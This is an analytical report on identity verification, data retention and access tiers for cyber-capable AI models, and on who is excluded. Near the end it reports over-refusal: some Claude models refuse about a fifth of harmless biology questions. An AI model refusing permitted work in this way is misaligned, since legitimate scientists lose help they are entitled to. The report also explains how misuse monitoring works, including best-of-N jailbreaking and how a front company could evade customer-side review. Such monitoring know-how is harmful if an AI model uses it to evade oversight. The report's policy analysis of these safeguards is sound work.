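A developer needs records to detect misuse of an account and trace it to a person. A user who wants wider access therefore hands over documents about herself, attaches her name to her questions, and usually lets the developer store those questions for a time.

### What developers and their contractors collect

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify people and businesses. According to Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects the ID and selfie and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic does not copy the images, but it can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but the help page gives no period and refers readers to Anthropic's privacy policy. Persona says it may keep an ID and selfie even after a user passes the check, because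 the business that ordered it needs a record or has a legal duty to keep one.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires similar documents and also gives no retention period. It lets each person verify only one account or organization. To enforce that limit, OpenAI or Persona presumably has to keep enough information to recognize someone who applies again. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

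| What the user provides | Who receives it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical government photo ID, and a live selfie if asked | Persona, for the developer | Not stated on either help page |
| An organization's legal name, address, and registration or tax number | Persona and the developer | Not stated on either help page |
| A description of the security work, with evidence such as redacted reports | The developer | Not stated on either help page |
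| Requests and replies | The developer, a cloud provider or the customer's own cloud storage | At least 30 days for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models; up to 30 days by default on OpenAI's API |

*OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user's complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, claims that Persona deletes face scans within three years and lets its business customers retrieve a person's ID. The three-year figure is one user's reading of Persona's terms. The retrieval claim fits Anthropic's description of its own access.

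Age checks require users to give up much less. Anthropic uses another company, Yoti, which deletes the selfie and documents as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A developer wants to be able to identify vetted security testers later, which this approach would prevent.

### What each record could reveal

An identity file puts a user at risk regardless of what they asked the model. A thief with a passport image and a matching selfie can try to open accounts in the victim's name, including approved AI accounts. The selfie will still match the victim's face after the passport is replaced.

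Linking users' names to their questions can harm them even if nobody steals their identity documents. A virologist's question about how a dangerous pathogen spreads looks much worse beside her name in a newspaper or a court file than it did in her laboratory. Anthropic discloses verification data when a valid legal process requires it. It also exempts content flagged by its automated systems from its 30-day deletion rule, so the questions that look most suspicious can stay on file longest. A mistaken flag could keep an ordinary professional question on file in this way, and in the earlier illustration of monitoring, 50 of the 72 flagged accounts belonged to honest users.

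Stored requests can also endanger a tester's clients. Suppose a testing firm finds 40 flaws a month with a model's help, and its clients take 90 days to fix each one. At any time, about 120 flaws are open to attack. The developer's logs would contain details of all 120 if it never deleted them, but only the newest 40 if it deleted them after 30 days. The firm's own files already contain all of these details, but the logs give an intruder a second place to look, which may be more attractive because it covers many firms.

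### Discord's ID photos

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had accessed data held by an outside customer support company. Discord identified about 70,000 users whose government ID photos the intruder may have seen. The support company had the photos because those users had appealed decisions about their age. People who claimed responsibility put the number of photos above two million, but Discord rejected that figure as part of an extortion attempt.

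The breach is relevant to AI access because the photos leaked from the handling of appeals. Verification programs need appeals, since honest applicants fail checks over something as minor as a blurry photo. An appeal requires someone to look at a document again, so the developer has to keep it longer or show it to more people. Deleting every image immediately would make this kind of leak less likely, but the developer would have to ask each rejected applicant to start over.

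### European rules on matching faces

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a passport photo is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data when software measures the face to confirm someone's identity, for example by comparing a selfie with the passport. Article 9 prohibits this processing unless an exception applies, and the most likely one here is the user's explicit consent.

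Consent counts only if the user gives it freely. A developer could argue that people who refuse verification can still use the default model. A user who can't do her job with that model could reply that she had no real choice. The developer's case would be stronger if users had another way to verify, such as a video call with a trained reviewer who compares the user's face with the ID photo by eye.

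Anthropic calls itself the data controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data and carries most of the legal duties. A controller may collect and keep only the data its purpose requires, and must tell people how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the controller must assess the risks before it starts. It generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

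The EU's AI Act is less strict about such checks. Its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

### Retention as a condition of access

Many banks, hospitals and law firms use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store their requests or the replies. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. A system that discards each request after examining it cannot compare a new variation with earlier ones.

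By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

Customers disliked the 30-day retention policy, as Anthropic had expected. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but never explained why that should be 30 days. An attacker who knows the retention period can spread an operation over a longer time.

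The Cyber Verification Program extends required data retention to everyone enrolled, except that an organization already exempt for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes these exemptions as temporary and meant for organizations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data. A bank's red team may therefore use the model's offensive skills with no record stored at Anthropic, while a freelance bug hunter with weaker skills unlocked has to accept retention. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust the bank more, but a regulatory duty to keep secrets is not evidence that every employee is honest. Real-time classifiers still check the bank's requests.

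OpenAI treats trusted access and zero data retention as separate. Approval for Daybreak does not include zero retention, and a customer who wants it must request it for a particular API organization and endpoint. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires API projects with zero retention to use an additional monitoring system. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on certain models from a particular customer after written notice. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may then store that customer's flagged content and have people read it.

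### Monitoring data that the developer cannot read

OpenAI's additional system is Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it in August as a contrast with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Under zero retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff then see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

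Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It works roughly as follows:

1. Requests and replies go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and the system deletes its temporary copies.
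2. The customer keeps the data for 30 days. Anthropic calls this zero data retention because Anthropic itself retains nothing.
3. Software scans the stored data for patterns, such as an attempt to develop attack tools or signs of a stolen key. Metz reports that the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes.
4. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that this lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, without their content.
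5. The customer's security staff read the conversations and report back to Anthropic, which gets an alert but cannot open the data.

This arrangement suits the testing firm with 120 open flaws, because the log sits in an environment the firm already has to protect. It also works well against a thief who has stolen the firm's key, because the firm wants to catch the thief and its staff know which projects are real. It works much worse against a front company, where the criminals themselves review the flagged conversations and can report that everything was authorized. Anthropic would still have the alert and could withdraw access, but it would have to decide without seeing the evidence. The arrangement may or may not catch a dishonest employee at an honest firm, depending largely on whether the reviewer is his friend.

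The system entered public beta on November 23, 2026, and was not yet generally available at the start of December. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud among the places where eligible customers can use it, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

The delay mattered most on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. Anthropic explains that Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flags that the verification program requires by default. Bedrock customers therefore could not join the program, whatever their credentials, unless they had a retention exemption, in which case Anthropic had already waived the review. Once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available, the customer's own staff can do the review, removing the obstacle. The program's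 page still described that as a future step on December 2, nine days after the beta had opened on Bedrock, so it is unclear whether joining the beta is enough to join the program.

### Proving an attribute without giving a name

These systems protect the content of requests, but the developer still knows who the customer is. An anonymous credential would hide the customer's name. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the basic idea in the 1980s. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) apply it to artificial intelligence in *Personhood Credentials*, which proposes that people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

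Suppose a professional body that accredits security testers issues such credentials.

1. The tester shows the body her passport and certificates. Her phone generates a secret number *s* and sends the body a sealed version of it, which commits her to *s* without revealing it.
2. The body signs a bundle containing *s*, the attribute *a* ("accredited tester") and an expiry date *e*. Her phone stores the signature.
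3. When she applies for access, the developer asks for proof of *a*. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which convinces the developer that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that she knows an *s* and an *e* which the body has signed together with *a*, and that *e* has not passed.
4. The developer checks the proof with the body's public key. It learns that an accredited tester is applying, but not her name, her number or the signature itself.

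The phone computes a new proof each time, so two proofs look unrelated even if the professional body and the developer compare their records. This property is called unlinkability.

The developer may also want to stop one tester from opening fifty accounts. Her phone can compute a pseudonym *P* = *H*(*d*)^*s*, where *d* is the developer's name and *H* maps that name to an element of a mathematical group. The group is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from *P* to *s*. The phone then proves that it computed *P* from the same *s* that the body signed. She always gets the same *P* at this developer and a different one at any other, and nobody can match the two. Adler and colleagues require a personhood credential to have both features, with a limit of one per person from each issuer and pseudonyms that different services cannot link.

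Proof of personhood alone would be a poor basis for access to exploits. Honest testers and criminals are all human, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The proof could still help against an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts. To be useful evidence of intent, a credential has to carry an attribute such as accreditation, and every detail added to it narrows down who the holder might be. For example, the developer may be able to guess the name of a holder who is "certified to test railway signals in Norway".

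Only the issuer would then hold her passport image, instead of every service she uses. If ten services each have an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks her file is about 9.6%. With a single issuer at the same risk, it is 1%, though a breach there would affect more people at once.

The credential doesn't hide what a user reveals in other ways. A company email address or a credit card would identify her, and naming her client's server in a request might too.

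### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU is building a system that could carry such proofs. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores official identity data and can hold attested attributes, such as a professional qualification. Users must be able to share one attribute and withhold the rest. The regulation also bars services from refusing a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user.

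The technical standards do not yet meet those aims. In the wallet's main credential formats, the issuer's signature is the same each time the user presents a credential, so two services could use it to match their records. Wallets can reduce this problem by collecting a batch of credentials and using each one once, but the issuer has seen every signature in the batch and could still identify the user by comparing records with a service. In 2024, a group of cryptographers criticized the design for this and recommended anonymous credentials instead. Work to add zero-knowledge proofs has begun, but the first wallets do not depend on it.

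A European tester cannot yet use the digital identity wallet with OpenAI or Anthropic, because both require a physical document and do not accept digital IDs. Rejecting digital IDs is an understandable defense against edited images, but a wallet credential carries a government's signature, which is harder to forge than the look of a plastic card.

### What unlinkability costs

Full unlinkability would prevent the monitoring for which Anthropic keeps data. If the tester sent each request with a fresh proof and no account, the developer could not tell whether a hundred variations of a prompt came from one attacker or a hundred people. It also could not enforce a ban, because the banned person could return with another valid proof.

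| Design | Monitoring across requests | Banning a user | Finding the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport check | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the passport was the user's own |
| Fresh proof for each request | No | Not by itself | No |
| Fixed pseudonym for each developer | Yes, at that developer | Yes, at that developer | No |
| Fixed pseudonym with a sealed name | Yes, at that developer | Yes, at that developer | Only if the key holders agree |

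Giving each user a fixed pseudonym that differs from one developer to the next looks like the best starting point. Each developer could link a user's activity on its own service, and so monitor her account as it does now, but her activity could not be linked across services. Pseudonyms weaken deterrence, though, because a user whom nobody can name risks only losing her access. Developers also could not warn one another about her, because her pseudonyms would not match.

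### Revocation and conditional disclosure

A credential may have to end early, for instance because the tester has lost her accreditation. The simplest method is to issue credentials that expire quickly. Her phone collects a new one every week, and the professional body stops issuing them when she no longer qualifies. She could still misuse the last one for up to a week.

A faster method uses a cryptographic accumulator, a single number that summarizes the list of all valid credentials. Her phone proves that her credential is on the list without revealing which entry. When the body removes her credential, the number changes and her next proof fails. She has to trust the body not to remove it by mistake or under pressure, and the developer has to trust the body to act promptly on complaints.

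Developers can also block a user without learning who she is or asking the issuer. In *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007), Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith describe a system in which each user proves that she was not behind any of the sessions on a list of abusive ones. No third party can unmask her. The work grows with the list, though, so if the list held 10,000 sessions, she would have to prove that each one was not hers every time she logged in. The scheme also does not show whether the developer had a good reason to block a session.

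Conditional disclosure can give investigators a name, which neither kind of revocation does. When the tester enrolls, her phone encrypts her name with the public key of an outside agent, such as a court, and proves to the developer that the encrypted name is the one the professional body signed. The developer stores the encrypted name but cannot read it. If the developer later finds serious misuse, it takes the evidence to the agent, which decides whether to decrypt the name.

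This restores much of the deterrent, but it gives someone the power to unmask every user. Designers can split the key among, say, five organizations so that any three must agree to unmask a user. Users then have to trust that no three will collude, have their parts of the key stolen, or receive an order from the same government. Developers have to trust that three will answer quickly, because an attack may be over in hours. If a thief used the tester's phone, the organizations would find the tester's name, not the thief's, just as customer records identified the customers whose stolen keys Storm-2139 used.

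The benefit would also differ between access tiers. A freelance researcher who applies for Defense Access could submit a proof instead of her passport image and would then give up little other privacy. Red Team Access goes only to organizations, so a credential could hide the individual tester but not the firm. The firm is probably more worried about the log of its clients' weaknesses, which an anonymous credential does not protect.

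## Who is left out

Some people will decide not to apply once they see what a developer asks for. Other honest users also lack an approved account, and they fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | What would give them access |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | A self-taught tester who wants to write exploits but has no company | A change in the rules |
| Eligible but unable to prove it | A bug hunter whose public record is under a nickname | Another accepted form of proof |
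| Unwilling to be checked | A software maintainer who won't send her passport to a contractor | A check that reveals less |
| Wrongly rejected | A firm whose reviewer misread a certificate | A correction |

When someone in any of these four groups sends a dual-use request, the service finds no approval and treats the request as if it came from an unknown user. A refusal would be false in all four cases, but each group needs a different remedy. For example, a better appeal process would not help the self-taught tester, because the reviewer applied the rule correctly.

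### People the rules do not admit

Anthropic limits its Cyber Verification Program to paid accounts, so a student on the free plan cannot apply. Approved users on the Pro plan have to buy usage credits to use the Mythos models. Individuals can get only Defense Access, so only organizations can get access for penetration testing and exploit development.

Anthropic does not explain why it excludes individuals from the higher tiers. One plausible reason is that those tiers rely on an employer to control devices, check backgrounds and take responsibility for misuse. A researcher who works alone has no employer to do this, however honest she is.

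Eligibility for Red Team Access depends partly on legal form. A testing firm can qualify with a recent CVE credit in its own name, and Anthropic states no minimum size or age. So a researcher who reports flaws through a one-person company could apply, but an equally able colleague who reports them under her own name could not.

Defense Access is enough for many individuals because bug hunters often need only to confirm that a flaw is real. According to Help Net Security, individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify. A beginner who lacks that record may want the model's help to build it.

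Anthropic says people without approval can use its general models to review code, patch known issues and triage alerts. But *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes those models' safeguards as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". In October, Anthropic listed malware analysis and exploit validation among the work its classifiers may interrupt. Malware analysts without approval may therefore lose the help they most wanted, while a programmer fixing her own website is little affected.

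Some people can benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. A maintainer who cannot or will not verify her identity could still have her code scanned. The offer doesn't help someone who defends a hospital's private network.

### What proof costs

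For a small testing firm with none of the stronger proofs, the main hurdles are getting two testers certified and waiting a year. The OSCP is one certificate that Anthropic accepts from in-house teams. In 2025, the company behind it charged about $1,700 for three months of course material and one exam attempt. Candidates get almost 24 hours for practical hacking and another 24 hours to write a report, and many prepare for months.

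Certifying two testers would therefore cost about $3,400, plus any retakes and lost working time. A busy London consultancy could earn that in a few days, but one certificate costs almost three months' pay for a tester who makes $600 a month.

A firm cannot pay to shorten the one-year wait. If two experienced testers founded a firm in June 2026, they would have to wait until June 2027 or find another form of proof. The quickest may be a CVE credit, which is free but requires finding and reporting a flaw. But the CVE list covers flaws in released products, while testers often find mistakes in one client's private systems, so a firm can do years of good confidential work without earning a credit.

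Names can also make it harder to qualify. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's, and links such as bug bounty profiles to be public. A researcher may have published under a nickname or a former name, or have a name with several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Reviewers could solve much of this by asking her to post a one-time code on the old profile to show that she controls it.

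Individuals also need a physical government photo ID. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, many of them children with unregistered births. Few of the 850 million are likely to be security researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many applicants the rule stops. Expired passports and refugee travel documents that the checking software does not recognize probably stop more applicants.

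### Checks that blind applicants cannot finish alone

Some people have a valid ID but cannot get through the check. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people verify themselves for US government services such as Social Security. They searched Reddit for posts about identity checks, fraud and benefits, and kept 219 of 1,091 after reading them. They then interviewed blind and low-vision people for about an hour each. (They give the number of interviewees as 16 in most places and 13 in others.)

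One interviewee lost access to a Social Security account because every photo of an ID failed the automatic quality check. The system gave no explanation that a screen reader could read aloud and offered no other way to verify. Another interviewee steadied his phone at elbow height and ran each photo through text-recognition software to check whether he had photographed the correct side. Several had trouble with one-time codes because their sessions expired while they fetched the codes from email.

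People who could not finish a check alone often turned to less secure methods, so a stricter check can expose the information it is supposed to protect. At a Social Security office, one interviewee had to say her Social Security number aloud in front of others because she could not see the screen or feel the buttons. Others let helpers read their documents or operate their devices.

The design of the check mattered as much as the technology. One man could use Apple's Face ID, which guides users with sound and vibration, but found the face check by ID.me, which verifies people for the government, much less accessible. Another interviewee had once verified by video call with a trained employee, who explained how to hold the document. That worked well, but companies rarely offered it.

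The study is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, but it cannot show how common they are. Oommen and Sharma had no sighted comparison group. They report that 26% of the posts in the Reddit sample concerned failed logins, but 52 of 219 is 24%, and their other percentages are also slightly too high. They also did not test the checks that AI developers use.

Those checks have the same steps, though, and Anthropic's list of things to prepare includes no alternative to the physical document and the phone camera. A blind security researcher might need a helper to photograph her passport, and the helper would see everything on it. A video call with a trained reviewer would spare her the need for a helper but cost more per applicant.

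### People who decline

Others could pass the check but refuse it, for the privacy reasons already described or because a client's contract forbids them to let anyone store its data. A developer who assumes that people who refuse have something to hide could be wrong about most of them. Suppose 20% of legitimate users and 60% of malicious ones refuse. Refusing is then evidence of bad intent, because it is three times as common among malicious users. But among 9,900 legitimate users and 100 malicious ones, 1,980 legitimate users and 60 malicious ones would refuse, so 97% of those who refuse would be legitimate.

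### Access by country

An organization's location can also count against it. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners in April 2026, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

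By early May, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and Spain had asked Brussels for more coordination, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, argued that the issue was Anthropic's duty to reduce the risks to Europeans, whether or not the EU got access to Mythos. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the EU got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that month.

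In late May, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, Mint reported. The US order of June 12 against foreign users then led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). Some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older preview model while ENISA was cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

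The US government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. Two weeks after the order, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organizations, whose foreign employees no longer needed an export license (ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), carrying a Reuters report). An honest German engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American bank but not at a German one. The rule makes more sense as a control on diversion than as a test of intent, because American authorities can inspect and punish an American bank more easily than a German one.

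Even people in the United States complained about how the government chose the organizations. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how it picked them or why it excluded everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

India had joined Project Glasswing earlier in June, and the shutdown came without warning. According to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’*, India's technology secretary, S. Krishnan, asked Washington for clear export rules and an assurance that it would not block advanced systems without notice. He got the impression that the US planned to keep access stable for countries it trusts. But Indian companies could not check which organizations were approved,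 because the list was not public.

Shutting countries out also gives them a reason to find other suppliers. During the ban, companies in China and Japan released models they compared to Anthropic's. One expert quoted in NDTV's *Did The US Get Insecure About the AI Arms Race* believed this competition helped persuade Washington to lift the ban. Another doubted the comparisons, because one Chinese company had measured its own results and the Japanese system passed requests to other companies' models.

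ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to a source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the UK's institute did not get it either. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, as the UK institute estimated, a three-month wait uses up 43% to 75% of a defender's head start.

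The US government still helps review every application for Anthropic's top tier. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organizations in the US and abroad eligible.

It is reasonable for Anthropic to be cautious about an applicant's legal environment and about military, intelligence or police customers, but this caution also counts against honest defenders, such as a firm that mainly protects police networks from ransomware. Anthropic also doesn't name the countries whose laws worry it. Its help page listed these factors in October, but the list was gone by December 2, so rejected applicants could no longer use it to work out why they might have been turned down.

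### Why biology is harder

A security tester can show a CVE credit or a certificate that employers in many countries recognize. Biologists have no close equivalent. Countries license work with dangerous pathogens differently, and often approve a laboratory or project rather than a person. A computational biologist who studies viral proteins may never need such approval. Wybitul acknowledges that certificates that are not available everywhere could exclude legitimate researchers. He suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime.

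He also mentions ORCID, a free registry of researchers, as a way to check people who want moderately risky information. It is open to scientists everywhere, but an impostor can register too. A permit to handle pathogens would be stronger evidence, but most biologists do not have one. A developer could ask for something in between, such as a letter from a university's safety committee, but that would exclude scientists whose institution has no such committee.

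Marshall and colleagues want institutions to oversee verified scientists. They note that neighboring fields have systems for verifying scientists this way, but nobody has systematically used them for AI and biosecurity. Scientists with the same affiliation can also be closely supervised at one university and supervised very little at another.

Scientists without access can lose ordinary help as well. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 144 biology questions that they thought no model should refuse. Most models answered over 98% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most refusals were of harmless questions about risky topics, which a virologist is likely to ask.

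She could switch to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that Marshall and colleagues wanted models to refuse for general users. Her exclusion therefore does her less harm, at least where the weaker model is good enough, but anyone with worse intentions can use the same model.

### What an adequate appeal would contain

A rejected applicant's main remedy is to reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. This helps a firm that forgot a document much more than one that had already sent everything but had a careless reviewer.

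Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it, so someone who mistyped a detail may have to wait for a rejection before reapplying. At Anthropic's target speeds, two reviews and the wait between them take 11 days for Defense Access and 35 days for Red Team Access. A security test often lasts only a week or two, so a firm could lose the contract because of the delay. A firm waiting for Red Team Access can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies.

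Anthropic can review appeals about identity checks, but its program page describes no appeal against a decision about a tier. An adequate one would contain:

1. A reason that the applicant can respond to, such as "this certificate has expired".
2. A second reviewer who did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it.
3. Another way to prove the same fact, such as a video call for someone who cannot photograph her passport.
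4. A deadline, and a way to finish work in progress under closer monitoring if the developer has withdrawn access and sees no immediate danger.

Giving reasons could teach impostors how to get in, as developers may worry, but the risk depends on the reason. A front company learns nothing new from being told that its registration is too recent, because the rule is public, but it would learn a lot from hearing that its phone number matches the one on three other applications. A developer could tell applicants which published requirements they failed to meet and show its fraud signals only to the second reviewer. If the US government objects for secret reasons, that reviewer would need a security clearance, and the applicant might learn only that the objection concerns national security.

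Under the EU's GDPR, people can generally ask for human review when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A failed automatic identity check might qualify if it caused someone to lose paid work. Only individuals have this right, so a rejected company could not use it.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge

A good appeal corrects individual mistakes, but it cannot show whether a program treats some kinds of applicants worse than others. To find that out, outsiders would need figures from the developer.

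| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate by country and type of applicant | Whether some groups fail more often | It leaves out people who never apply |
| Share of applicants who give up, by step | Which checks are hardest to complete | Some of them are impostors |
| Share of rejections later reversed | How often the first review was wrong | It stays low if appeals are difficult |
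| Typical and longest waiting times | Who has to wait for access | A few complicated cases can distort it |

Approval rates alone could make an unequal program look fair. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 honest security researchers. In the first, 900 apply and the developer approves 810. In the second, few people can afford the certificates, so only 200 apply and the developer approves 180. The approval rate is 90% in both countries, but 81% of researchers in the first have access and only 18% in the second.

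No developer appears to publish any of these figures for its access program. Anthropic publishes target times and says that Red Team reviews take longer, but not how much longer.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about publishing membership figures and approval rates. If a tier had only two members in a small country, a national figure could identify them, and attackers could use detailed approval rates to choose which kind of applicant to imitate. Reporting by region, once or twice a year, would reduce both risks. A developer could also let an outside auditor submit pairs of test applications that come from different countries but contain equally strong evidence. Unlike approval rates, the results would not depend on who had chosen to apply.
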